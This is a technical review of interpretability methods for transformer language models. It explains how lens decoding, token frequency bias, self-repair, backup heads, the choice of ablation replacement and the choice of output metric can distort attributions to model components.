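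Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where the model had to compute a known intermediate concept, such as Mars, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Removing its directions from the state also changed the output about twice as much on multi-step questions, so the directions it finds affect the output rather than just correlating with it.

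Rank is still central to how researchers use the lens. Its interactive viewer shows the top-ranked token at each position and layer. If the user pins a token, the viewer adds a heatmap of that token's rank and a line chart of its rank across layers.

Those charts don't measure progress towards the next token, however. J averages over the current position and all later ones, so a highly ranked token is one the model might produce at some point. The Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since they designed the lens to find what the model is working with. Its readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. A poor rank for the correct next token is therefore weak evidence that the components at that layer are unimportant.

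The reviewer replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of experimenter error or the weaker model. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce various false positives.

### Frequent tokens get good ranks for free

Correcting the coordinates doesn't make the vocabulary a level field. GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding a learned vector β to the rescaled state. *logitlens wob*, a short derivation, shows what this last step does to the logit lens:

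logit(t) = (rescaled state)·w(t) + β·w(t)

The term β·w(t) is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. It is the same for every prompt and every layer.

This bonus is closely related to how common a token is. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between the bonus and token frequency in GPT-2 small. Removing β made the model give rare words more probability and common words less. The divergence between its average predictions and the word frequencies in its training data rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, it rose only to 0.17.

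The bonus does no harm in the final prediction, because common words are more likely to come next and the model has learned to account for that. But in an early layer, the bonus can give "the" a good rank before the model has computed anything about the prompt. A component that then raises the logit of "the" gets little credit, because few tokens still rank above "the".

An independent 2026 test on GPT-2 small measured the effect on rank. The experimenter fitted a Jacobian lens and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, using the median rank of the model's own eventual first choice. The correlation between the bonus and the logarithm of token frequency was 0.656. Removing the bonus changed the ranks at layer 0 dramatically:

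| Lens | Median rank with the bonus | Median rank without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 43 | 910 |
| Jacobian lens | 2,759 | 40,992 |

Random order would give a median rank of about 25,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary. Without the bonus, the logit lens still did far better than that, so its reading at layer 0 was not based on frequency alone. The Jacobian lens, also without the bonus, did worse than random order, so its apparently moderate rank of 2,759 came from the bonus.

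In another trial, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J. The full Jacobian lens had done worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, but this cut-down version did better at seven. Its top five tokens were generic filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts. Text often continues with a comma or a common word, so a lens that nearly always predicts these can get a good median rank while extracting almost nothing from the state.

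The test is less informative about whether the Jacobian lens works. It used few prompts and covered only GPT-2 small and medium, with 124 and 355 million parameters, from a family on which the logit lens does well. The experimenter fitted the lens first on 30 sequences and later on 150, compared with the original 1,000. Gurnee and colleagues found ten enough to beat the other lenses, but on a much larger model and a different task. The fit was also sensitive to its settings, since leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. The lens lost at next-token prediction, as Gurnee and colleagues also reported for theirs. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain away because that task should have suited it better.

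Frequent tokens may have an advantage even without the added vector β. Many newer models use RMS normalisation, which leaves it out. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the Jacobian lens for this case, and dividing by the state's size doesn't reorder the tokens. But the review suggests that more common tokens may have longer unembedding vectors. Their logits would then vary more, so they would reach the top of the list more often by chance.

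The tuned lens adds its own constant, the vector b. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top choices after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. By the final layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of those early choices. The researchers conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as they take in the context. With the logit lens, however, most of the top tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent, which they attribute to the logit lens failing to decode those layers.

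Two checks tested whether the tuned lens itself was producing the frequent tokens. The first compared each token's average probability in early layers with its average in the final output, and the two matched. In the second, the lens was retrained with the influence of the word "the" on training reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top choice in early layers.

Neither check settles the question. A lens that ignored the prompt and always output the model's average probabilities would pass the first check perfectly. The second check changed only one word's influence. Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequency lies along a particular direction in GPT-2's output space, so training on the other common words could have pushed b in that direction and raised "the" too.

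Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of something like this. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A did almost nothing, and nearly all the difference from the logit lens came from the bias term b. They conclude that the tuned lens's advantage in those layers comes from ignoring the input. Gupta and colleagues studied a different model, Pythia, and could still be right about it. But a high rank for "the" under the tuned lens is not enough to show that the early layers predict it.

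### Later components erase what earlier ones wrote

An accurate reading at one layer can still mislead if later layers delete the information it was based on. The residual stream can hold only a limited amount of information, and researchers had suggested that some components remove information once it is no longer needed. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example of this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

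To track a component's output b through the model, they calculated how much of it was present in another vector a:

projection ratio = (a·b) / (b·b)

A ratio of 1 means that b is fully present, a ratio of 0 means that it is absent, and a negative ratio means that a points the opposite way. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third layer. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed a median of 90.7% of its output.

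The researchers next tested whether these heads were responding to L0H2 or just happened to write against it. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what the heads copy, changing nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's heads then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading L0H2's output.

Direct logit attribution counts what L0H2 writes and what the erasing heads remove as separate contributions. Janiak and colleagues measured both contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, at every position in 30 samples. The two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.702). For each unit that L0H2 appeared to contribute, the erasing heads removed about 0.61 on average.

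They then constructed prompts to exploit this. L0H2's output happened to align with the unembedding directions of four tokens, including "bottom". For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and direct logit attribution assigns a sizeable share of that difference to L0H2. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed, and the same held for the other three prompts. The head favours "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard, so it can't be computing the answer from the context. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the heads with the highest attribution on each prompt.

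Rank readings would have the same problem. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit of "bottom" and later heads subtract 1.8. Decoding after each layer could show the rank of "bottom" improving and then getting worse. The early head would look helpful and the later ones harmful, although together they add only 0.2. A component that lowers the correct token's logit may therefore be offsetting another component's contribution rather than promoting a different answer.

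Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers. A constant preference for "bottom" helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so averaging tends to cancel it out. They also recommend activation patching, which captures indirect effects. They studied one head in one small model, so it is unclear how common such large-scale erasure is.

The Jacobian lens should partly discount outputs that later layers erase, because J includes the average response of those layers. If later heads reliably remove a direction, little of it should remain after multiplying by J. The tuned lens could also learn to shrink that direction, since it wouldn't help predict the final output.

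### Neurons that change confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence through the final normalisation. They write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they barely change any logit directly. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among its 768. Writing in them still makes the state larger, so the final normalisation divides by a larger σ and shrinks the differences between logits.

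The study tested this by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once with σ free to change and once with σ held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on prediction error was about the same in both versions. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with σ fixed, which means that much of their influence came through the normalisation. When a passage repeated itself, preventing one of these neurons from rising above its average activation reduced the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, by up to 70%.

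In the four-head example, the correct token's final logit is 1.1 higher than that of the next most likely token, which makes it about three times as probable. If a neuron doubled σ, the margin would fall to 0.55 and the ratio to about 1.7, but the rank would still be 0.

In a model with the added vector β, a neuron unrelated to either of the top two tokens can occasionally swap their order by changing σ, because σ divides the state but not the bonus from β. Suppose "plasma" has a logit of 10 from the state and no bonus, while "the" has 8 from the state and a bonus of 1.5. "Plasma" leads 10 to 9.5. If σ doubles, "the" leads 5.5 to 5.

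The same study identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them, in Pythia 410M, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. When it is active and the correct token is rare, that token's rank should improve whatever the prompt is about, so a rank-based score could make the neuron look as if it helps to identify the answer. To test how much each neuron acts through frequency, the researchers ablated it while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. If most of the ablation's effect disappears under this constraint, the neuron was acting mainly through frequency.

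### What the corrections fix

| Correction | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | Different coordinates in early layers; the missing average output of later layers | It can guess the answer from clues, and its constant can favour frequent tokens |
| Jacobian lens | Different coordinates, without training the lens to predict the output | It mixes the next token with later ones, and early layers are noisy |
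| Removing β | The fixed bonus for frequent tokens | Frequency can also enter through the state, the unembedding or the lens |
| Averaging over varied answers, plus patching | Credit for outputs that later components erase | Averaging can also hide a head that matters for only one kind of answer |
| Comparing results with σ free and σ fixed | Effects that pass through the final normalisation | The comparison needs a measure that responds to confidence, such as probability |

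A better lens gives more accurate logits, but rank is still a step function of those logits, so none of these corrections removes the misattribution in the four-head example.

Gupta and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they used the tuned lens to find the layer where a model moves from gathering the possible answers to choosing between them. They defined it as the first layer where the answer options are the top-ranked tokens, such as A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question. To check this without a lens, they took the state at a given layer of a run on a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they did this in early layers, but beyond a certain layer it answered "positive" or "negative".

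The two methods agreed well for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not for Llama3-8B, where the rank criterion put the change too late. On sentiment questions, "neutral" was among the top tokens in the middle layers although it wasn't an option. On multiple-choice questions, three of the four letters reached the top four early, and a lowercase letter sometimes took the remaining place. One extra token was enough to make the criterion detect the change late, even though the model had already narrowed down its answers.

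## Why removing a component can hide or exaggerate its role

Ablation, unlike partial decoding, tests whether the model needs a component. But an ablation score measures the change in the model's output after later components have reacted to the altered state. Those reactions can shrink or inflate the score, and so can the value the researcher substitutes for the component's output.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair, the model's reaction to an ablation, as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit fell by 0.8 instead, self-repair would be −0.3, and the ablation score would exceed the head's direct contribution.

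### AND and OR structures

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem using an example in which two components, here called P and Q, feed a third, R, and only R connects to the output. R needs the right input from both P and Q in an AND structure, but from only one of them in an OR structure.

| Structure | Patching corrupted outputs into a clean run | Patching clean outputs into a corrupted run |
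|---|---|---|
| AND | P, Q and R each break the behaviour, so the search finds all three | Only R restores the behaviour, so the search misses P and Q |
| OR | Only R breaks the behaviour, so the search misses P and Q | P, Q and R each restore the behaviour, so the search finds all three |

The "Nobel Peace" mechanism is an AND structure, which needs all its parts to work, so restoring its head alone had no effect. In an OR structure, where either P or Q is enough, corrupting P has no effect because Q still works. Ablating components in an ordinary run resembles corrupting them, so it tends to miss components that can substitute for each other.

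Rank can make components whose effects simply add up look like one of these structures. In the four-head example, the correct token keeps rank 0 only if A and at least two of B, C and D are present. If we remove one head at a time, only removing A changes the rank. If we start with all four heads removed and restore one at a time, the rank never changes, because A brings the token's logit only to 3, below all fifty competitors, and the other heads add less. In both tests, the logit would change by 3 for A and by 1 for each of the others.

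### One layer, two prompts

In an independent 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, patching and ablation gave very different results. The prompt listed four fruits and then counted off three of them, leaving the model to name the fourth. The missing fruit was mango in the clean prompt and orange in the corrupted prompt, which counted off mango in place of orange.

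The logit of "Mango" minus that of "Orange" was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Patching layer 12's clean attention output into the corrupted run closed 79.9% of that gap. Within the layer, patching head 4 or head 9 alone closed 17.2%, but patching both closed 74.8%, which resembles an AND structure. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so their outputs must combine later in the model.

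Ablation gave a different result. Setting layer 12's attention output to zero on the clean prompt left 92.6% of the logit difference. On the corrupted prompt, it moved the difference from −10.72 to 0.08, removing the preference for "Orange". The experimenter concluded that other paths can supply the answer on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one.

There is another possible explanation. The corrupted prompt is an equally valid example of the task, with its own right answer, so it isn't obvious why it should have fewer working paths. Each logit difference can be split into a part that is the same on both prompts and a part that changes sign with the right answer:

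| | Same on both prompts | Changes sign with the answer | Clean total | Corrupted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −0.7 | 10.0 | 9.35 | −10.72 |
| Layer 12 attention set to zero | 4.4 | 4.3 | 8.66 | 0.08 |

Zeroing the layer's attention removed more than half of the part that tracks the answer. It also pushed both prompts about 5 logits towards "Mango". These changes nearly cancel on the clean prompt and add up on the corrupted one. So the layer may matter about equally on both prompts, and the 92.6% may be partly due to the push happening to favour the right answer. A single pair of prompts isn't enough to tell whether the push is a side effect of the zeros or comes from other paths. Repeating the experiment with the fruits in different roles would help.

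### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup name movers Wang and colleagues discovered are the standard example of an OR structure in a real model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these heads compensate when the name movers are removed. On the paper's prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name was 2.57 higher than its logit for the incorrect one. Removing all three name movers reduced this difference only to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the difference fell by a further 0.57.

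Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find backups, because a head that does nothing until another one fails gets the same score as a head that never matters. Gong and colleagues instead measured each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and with them removed, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation. When they replaced the name movers in this test with other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the figure fell to about 40%, so the growth was specific to losing the name movers.

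The evidence is weaker for circuits that are less well understood. Growth agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in the much larger Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the removed layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

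Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model compensated for removed components even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor models that can work without them.

A component can have an ablation score of zero for two different reasons. A later component may cancel its output in every ordinary run, so removing it doesn't change the model's output. Or a later component may contribute nothing in ordinary runs but take over when the first one is removed. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare the later component's contribution before and after the removal.

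### The four heads with compensation

Suppose a researcher removes head A, which contributes 3 to the correct token's logit of 6, and later components restore 70% of that contribution. The logit falls to 5.1 instead of 3. The strongest competitor has a logit of 4.9, so the correct token stays at rank 0 even though A contributes half of its logit. The rank would also stay the same with any compensation above about 63%, because the correct token's logit would fall by less than its original lead of 1.1.

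Heimersheim and Nanda are not very concerned about backups, because the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. In this example, the remaining effect would be visible in the logit, which falls by 0.9, but not in the rank.

The logit can also be misleading. If nothing compensates for B, removing B lowers the logit by 1.0, slightly more than removing A does. B would then look more important than A, even though A adds three times as much. A continuous measure shows partial losses that rank can miss, but it doesn't correct for compensation.

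### Self-repair in single heads

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single attention heads on ordinary text, in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens on which it had the largest direct effect.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much between tokens that no single figure, such as 70%, would describe it. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the head's removal. A researcher therefore can't reliably correct ablation scores by dividing them by an average repair rate.

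**Normalisation.** One cause of self-repair is surprisingly simple. Removing a head usually makes the final state smaller, so the normalisation divides by a smaller σ and enlarges what is left. If σ′ is the value after ablation, and no other component changes its output, then:

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in the head's direct effect

If σ/σ′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 to a logit of 15. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

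This kind of repair only rescales the logits, which keeps their order the same. It therefore restores part of the lost logit but none of the lost rank, except where the normalisation also adds a constant.

Another cause is **anti-erasure**, in which removing a head also stops a later neuron from cancelling part of that head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens studied.

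But the neurons that do the repair differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Holding the same neurons constant on every prompt would therefore miss much of the repair.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may follow from the way models build predictions. If each layer reduces the error left by earlier layers, several heads may be able to make the same correction. The first head normally makes it, but if that head is removed, the error remains for a later one to correct. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of putting the model into states that no real input would produce, as the effect of normalisation seems to be.

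### Compensation that was already there

Two studies from autumn 2026 found evidence that much of the "repair" seen after a component is removed comes from opposition already present in the intact model, although the word suggests that components switch on in response to damage.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, a layer's output pointed partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's output, mainly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

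The researchers then scaled one layer's output between zero and double its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in line with that output. At zero, some layers wrote in the same direction as the missing output. This is the end of a continuous trend, though it looks like repair. The trend can't fully explain repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but its neighbouring layers don't show this pattern.

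Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the idea on smaller units, mostly neurons, in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two core neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

λ is the signal left in the core neurons. It is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when their activations are halfway between those for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 when the two are swapped. A negative slope γ means the unit counteracts the core neurons, so its contribution rises as their signal falls.

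Of the 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at values in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven worked against the signal.

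Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures come from different tasks and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in the four larger models, and they chose units whose outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth. The proportion of opposing units could be quite different for other tasks or units.

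If compensation does grow in proportion to the signal removed, it must also depend on the replacement value. For a replacement value v, Ahmad and colleagues calculate:

λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two versions of a statement, and Δ is its activation on the opposite version minus its activation on the current one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 6 on its false version. Setting it to 5 gives λ = 0 and removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives λ = 5 on the true statement, which is five times the normal signal for "true". On the false version, setting it to zero gives λ = −5, which is an equally strong signal for "true".

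### What to put in the component's place

Researchers mainly use four replacements:

| Method | What replaces the output | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Also removes the component's average output, which later components may rely on |
| Mean ablation | The average output over a set of prompts | Keeps whatever those prompts have in common, and may not resemble any real output |
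| Resample ablation | The output on a different prompt | Can add evidence for a different answer, and varies with the prompt drawn |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage to the model's predictions | Has to be fitted for each component and task |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement between zero and mean ablation to the head's average output, which only zero ablation removes. Removing that average can be enough to change a token's rank. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of every name on every prompt. "Mary" has a logit of 12, "the" has 10.5 and "John" has 8.5. Zeroing the head lowers "Mary" to 10 and "John" to 6.5, so "the" moves into first place. Mean ablation leaves all three logits unchanged. A researcher who used zero ablation to find the heads that favor "Mary" over other names would wrongly include this one.

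The replacement also affects the size of the state. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that σ shrank on 91% of the tokens studied under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token. There were no later attention or MLP layers to respond to the change, so only the normalisation could have caused the increase.

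Resampled outputs are more realistic, but they may not fit the rest of the state. A name mover's output from a prompt about Alice promotes "Alice", so substituting it adds support for a competing token as well as removing support for "Mary". McGrath and colleagues found that results varied substantially with the prompt that supplied the replacement, and they averaged over 15 such prompts.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters much more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced accuracy on grammar tests. The correlation between the two sets of reductions was at least 0.988 in most of the models, whose average activations were close to zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages were often far from zero. Much of the research on circuits and backups uses GPT-2,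 so those results may be unusually sensitive to the choice of ablation.

Different ablation methods can agree, even in GPT-2. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked as the most important under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in activations from another prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mainly uses zero ablation, but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation to check whether the findings depend on that choice.

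### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In another independent experiment from 2026, the choice reversed the conclusion. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's state into thousands of separate features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second appearance of a repeated word or phrase. To find which attention head caused this response, the experimenter ablated heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences in which an earlier token reappeared at the end.

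| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature with zero ablation | Change with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 clearly appears to drive the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 2 has the largest effect, but that effect is to strengthen the feature, so no head seems to drive it. The experimenter had drafted a write-up naming head 3 before trying mean ablation, and then concluded that the simple explanation was wrong.

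However, mean ablation may be the misleading method here, because the experimenter averaged each head's output over the same sequences, all of which contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals that a token has repeated, its average output would still carry that signal, so mean ablation would largely preserve it. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by averaging over prompts without a repeated name. Averaging over sequences without repeats would be a useful test.

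The experiment covered one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run. The result was more consistent for a second feature, which fell by about 30% under both methods when the experimenter ablated head 6.

### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson try to remove a component's information without adding anything misleading. They distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm the prediction. Deletion removes information about the current prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or combine signals that never occur together. A measure of importance should count the harm from deletion but not the harm from spoofing.

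Their method replaces the component's output with a single constant, a*:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when a replaces the component's output

The researchers start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. The resulting value, a*, is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the current one.

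No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, a*. Zero and the mean are constants, and resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random. The average loss over many constants can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Zero ablation and replacement with a* both delete all the information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from zero ablation to spoofing.

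On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. By this measure, about two-thirds of a typical mean-ablation score and almost nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation score came from the replacement rather than from losing the component's information.

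Li and Janson also compared each method with patching from a matched prompt that used different names. Such prompts keep most of the original wording, so they should cause less spoofing, but researchers have to design them separately for each task. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like this benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

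This is good evidence that optimal ablation reduces the harm from badly chosen replacements. But it doesn't remove compensation, because later components still react to the constant. It could even increase compensation, since fitting selects the constant that lets the rest of the model recover best. So a name mover with effective backups could get a low score under optimal ablation as well.

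## What continuous measures correct and what they miss

The result of an ablation or patching experiment also depends on how the researcher measures the change in the output. Researchers who want to give partial credit, which rank doesn't allow, use measures that respond to any change in the logits. The same contribution can score very differently on the four most common ones.

### Four measures of the same change

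The logit difference compares the correct answer with one wrong answer that the researcher has chosen:

logit difference = logit(correct) − logit(wrong)

In patching experiments, researchers usually rescale it so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

normalised logit difference = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term on the right is the logit difference in that run. If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 0, the patch scores 0.5.

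Log-probability and probability take the rest of the vocabulary into account:

log-probability = logit(correct) − log Σ exp(logit(t)), summed over every token t

probability = exp(log-probability)

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares two whole distributions. If P(t) is the probability of token t in the original run and Q(t) is its probability after the intervention, then:

KL divergence = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over every token t

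It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a component adds 2 to the correct token's logit and changes nothing else. The effect on each measure depends on how probable the token already was:

| Measure | Token starts at 0.1% | Token starts at 30% | Token starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Log-probability | +1.99 | +0.93 | +0.01 |
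| Probability | +0.6 points | +46 points | +0.9 points |
| KL divergence from the starting output | 0.004 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The logit difference rises by 2 each time and never saturates. But it doesn't change when only a third token's logit changes, or when both answers' logits shift equally.

Log-probability rises almost one-for-one with the correct token's logit while the token is improbable, but barely rises once the token has almost all the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda show it levelling off after layer 17 in the Eiffel Tower experiment on GPT-2 medium. Log-probability also can't distinguish a component that promotes "Mary" from one that promotes every name.

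Probability has the same limitation. It also barely changes with the token's logit when it is near 0 or 1, so most of the credit goes to whichever component acts while the probability is in the middle of the range. Probability can't fall below zero either, which limits how much harm it can measure.

KL divergence responds to changes anywhere in the vocabulary, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token became more or less likely. Subtracting 2 from the logit of a token with 30% probability gives a divergence of 0.30, and adding 2 also gives a positive divergence. For a small change d to the logit of a token with probability p, the divergence is about p(1 − p)d²/2, so a component that contributes half as much to the logit gets about a quarter of the score.

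Some researchers use the correct token's logit. It works well in practice, but its zero point is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest shifting the logits so that they average zero, which stops a component from scoring well by raising all of them.

The four-head example shows how much the choice matters. The correct token ends with a logit of 6, and fifty competitors have logits between 4.1 and 4.9. If the competitors are evenly spaced and all other tokens are too improbable to matter, the correct token has a probability of 8.0%. Removing one head then has these effects:

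| Measure | Removing A | Removing B, C or D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Fall in log-probability | 2.92 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| Fall in probability | 7.6 points | 4.9 points | 1.5 |
| KL divergence from the intact output | 0.16 | 0.03 | 5.7 |

All four measures give B, C and D equal, nonzero credit, which rank did not. But only the first two come close to the true ratio of 3 between A's contribution and each of the others. Probability understates A's lead because removing B alone eliminates 61% of the token's probability, so removing A cannot eliminate three times as much. KL divergence overstates A's lead because it grows faster than the contribution.

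### Why logit difference suits a running sum

Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the sum over the vocabulary, so the logit difference is also the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. With the normalisation factor σ held fixed and constant terms left aside, it splits into one term per component:

logit difference = (1/σ) × Σ c·(w(correct) − w(wrong)), summed over the embedding and every component's output c

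Each component adds its own amount to the logits, regardless of what the others add. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes logits the natural unit for a transformer. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it can't easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 points, because it would have to adjust its output to what the other components add.

Their example is a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. When "John" is the repeated name, the component always adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary". Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the other components, including any the researcher has patched.

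The argument has limits because some components, such as the compensating ones, do respond to the current logit difference, and entropy neurons scale all the logits by changing σ. Heimersheim and Nanda say only that the approach works well in practice. They recommend calculating several measures, since this takes little extra work once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most.

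### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda describe their 2023 paper as the first systematic study of how choices such as the metric affect activation patching. They compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence, but didn't test rank. Their results show that continuous measures can disagree with one another, but the case against rank depends on other evidence.

One experiment concerned factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had argued in 2022 that the model retrieves a fact in its MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts about different subjects and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each token position. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

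| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token appears far more important than the middle ones if measured by probability, but only slightly more important if measured by logit difference. With added noise, the two measures differ even on which position matters more.

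Nobody knows the true ratio, so the experiment can't show which measure is right. But the disagreement is in the expected direction, because a position that restores much of the lost logit can push the answer into the range where probability rises steeply, while positions that restore less leave it where probability barely changes.

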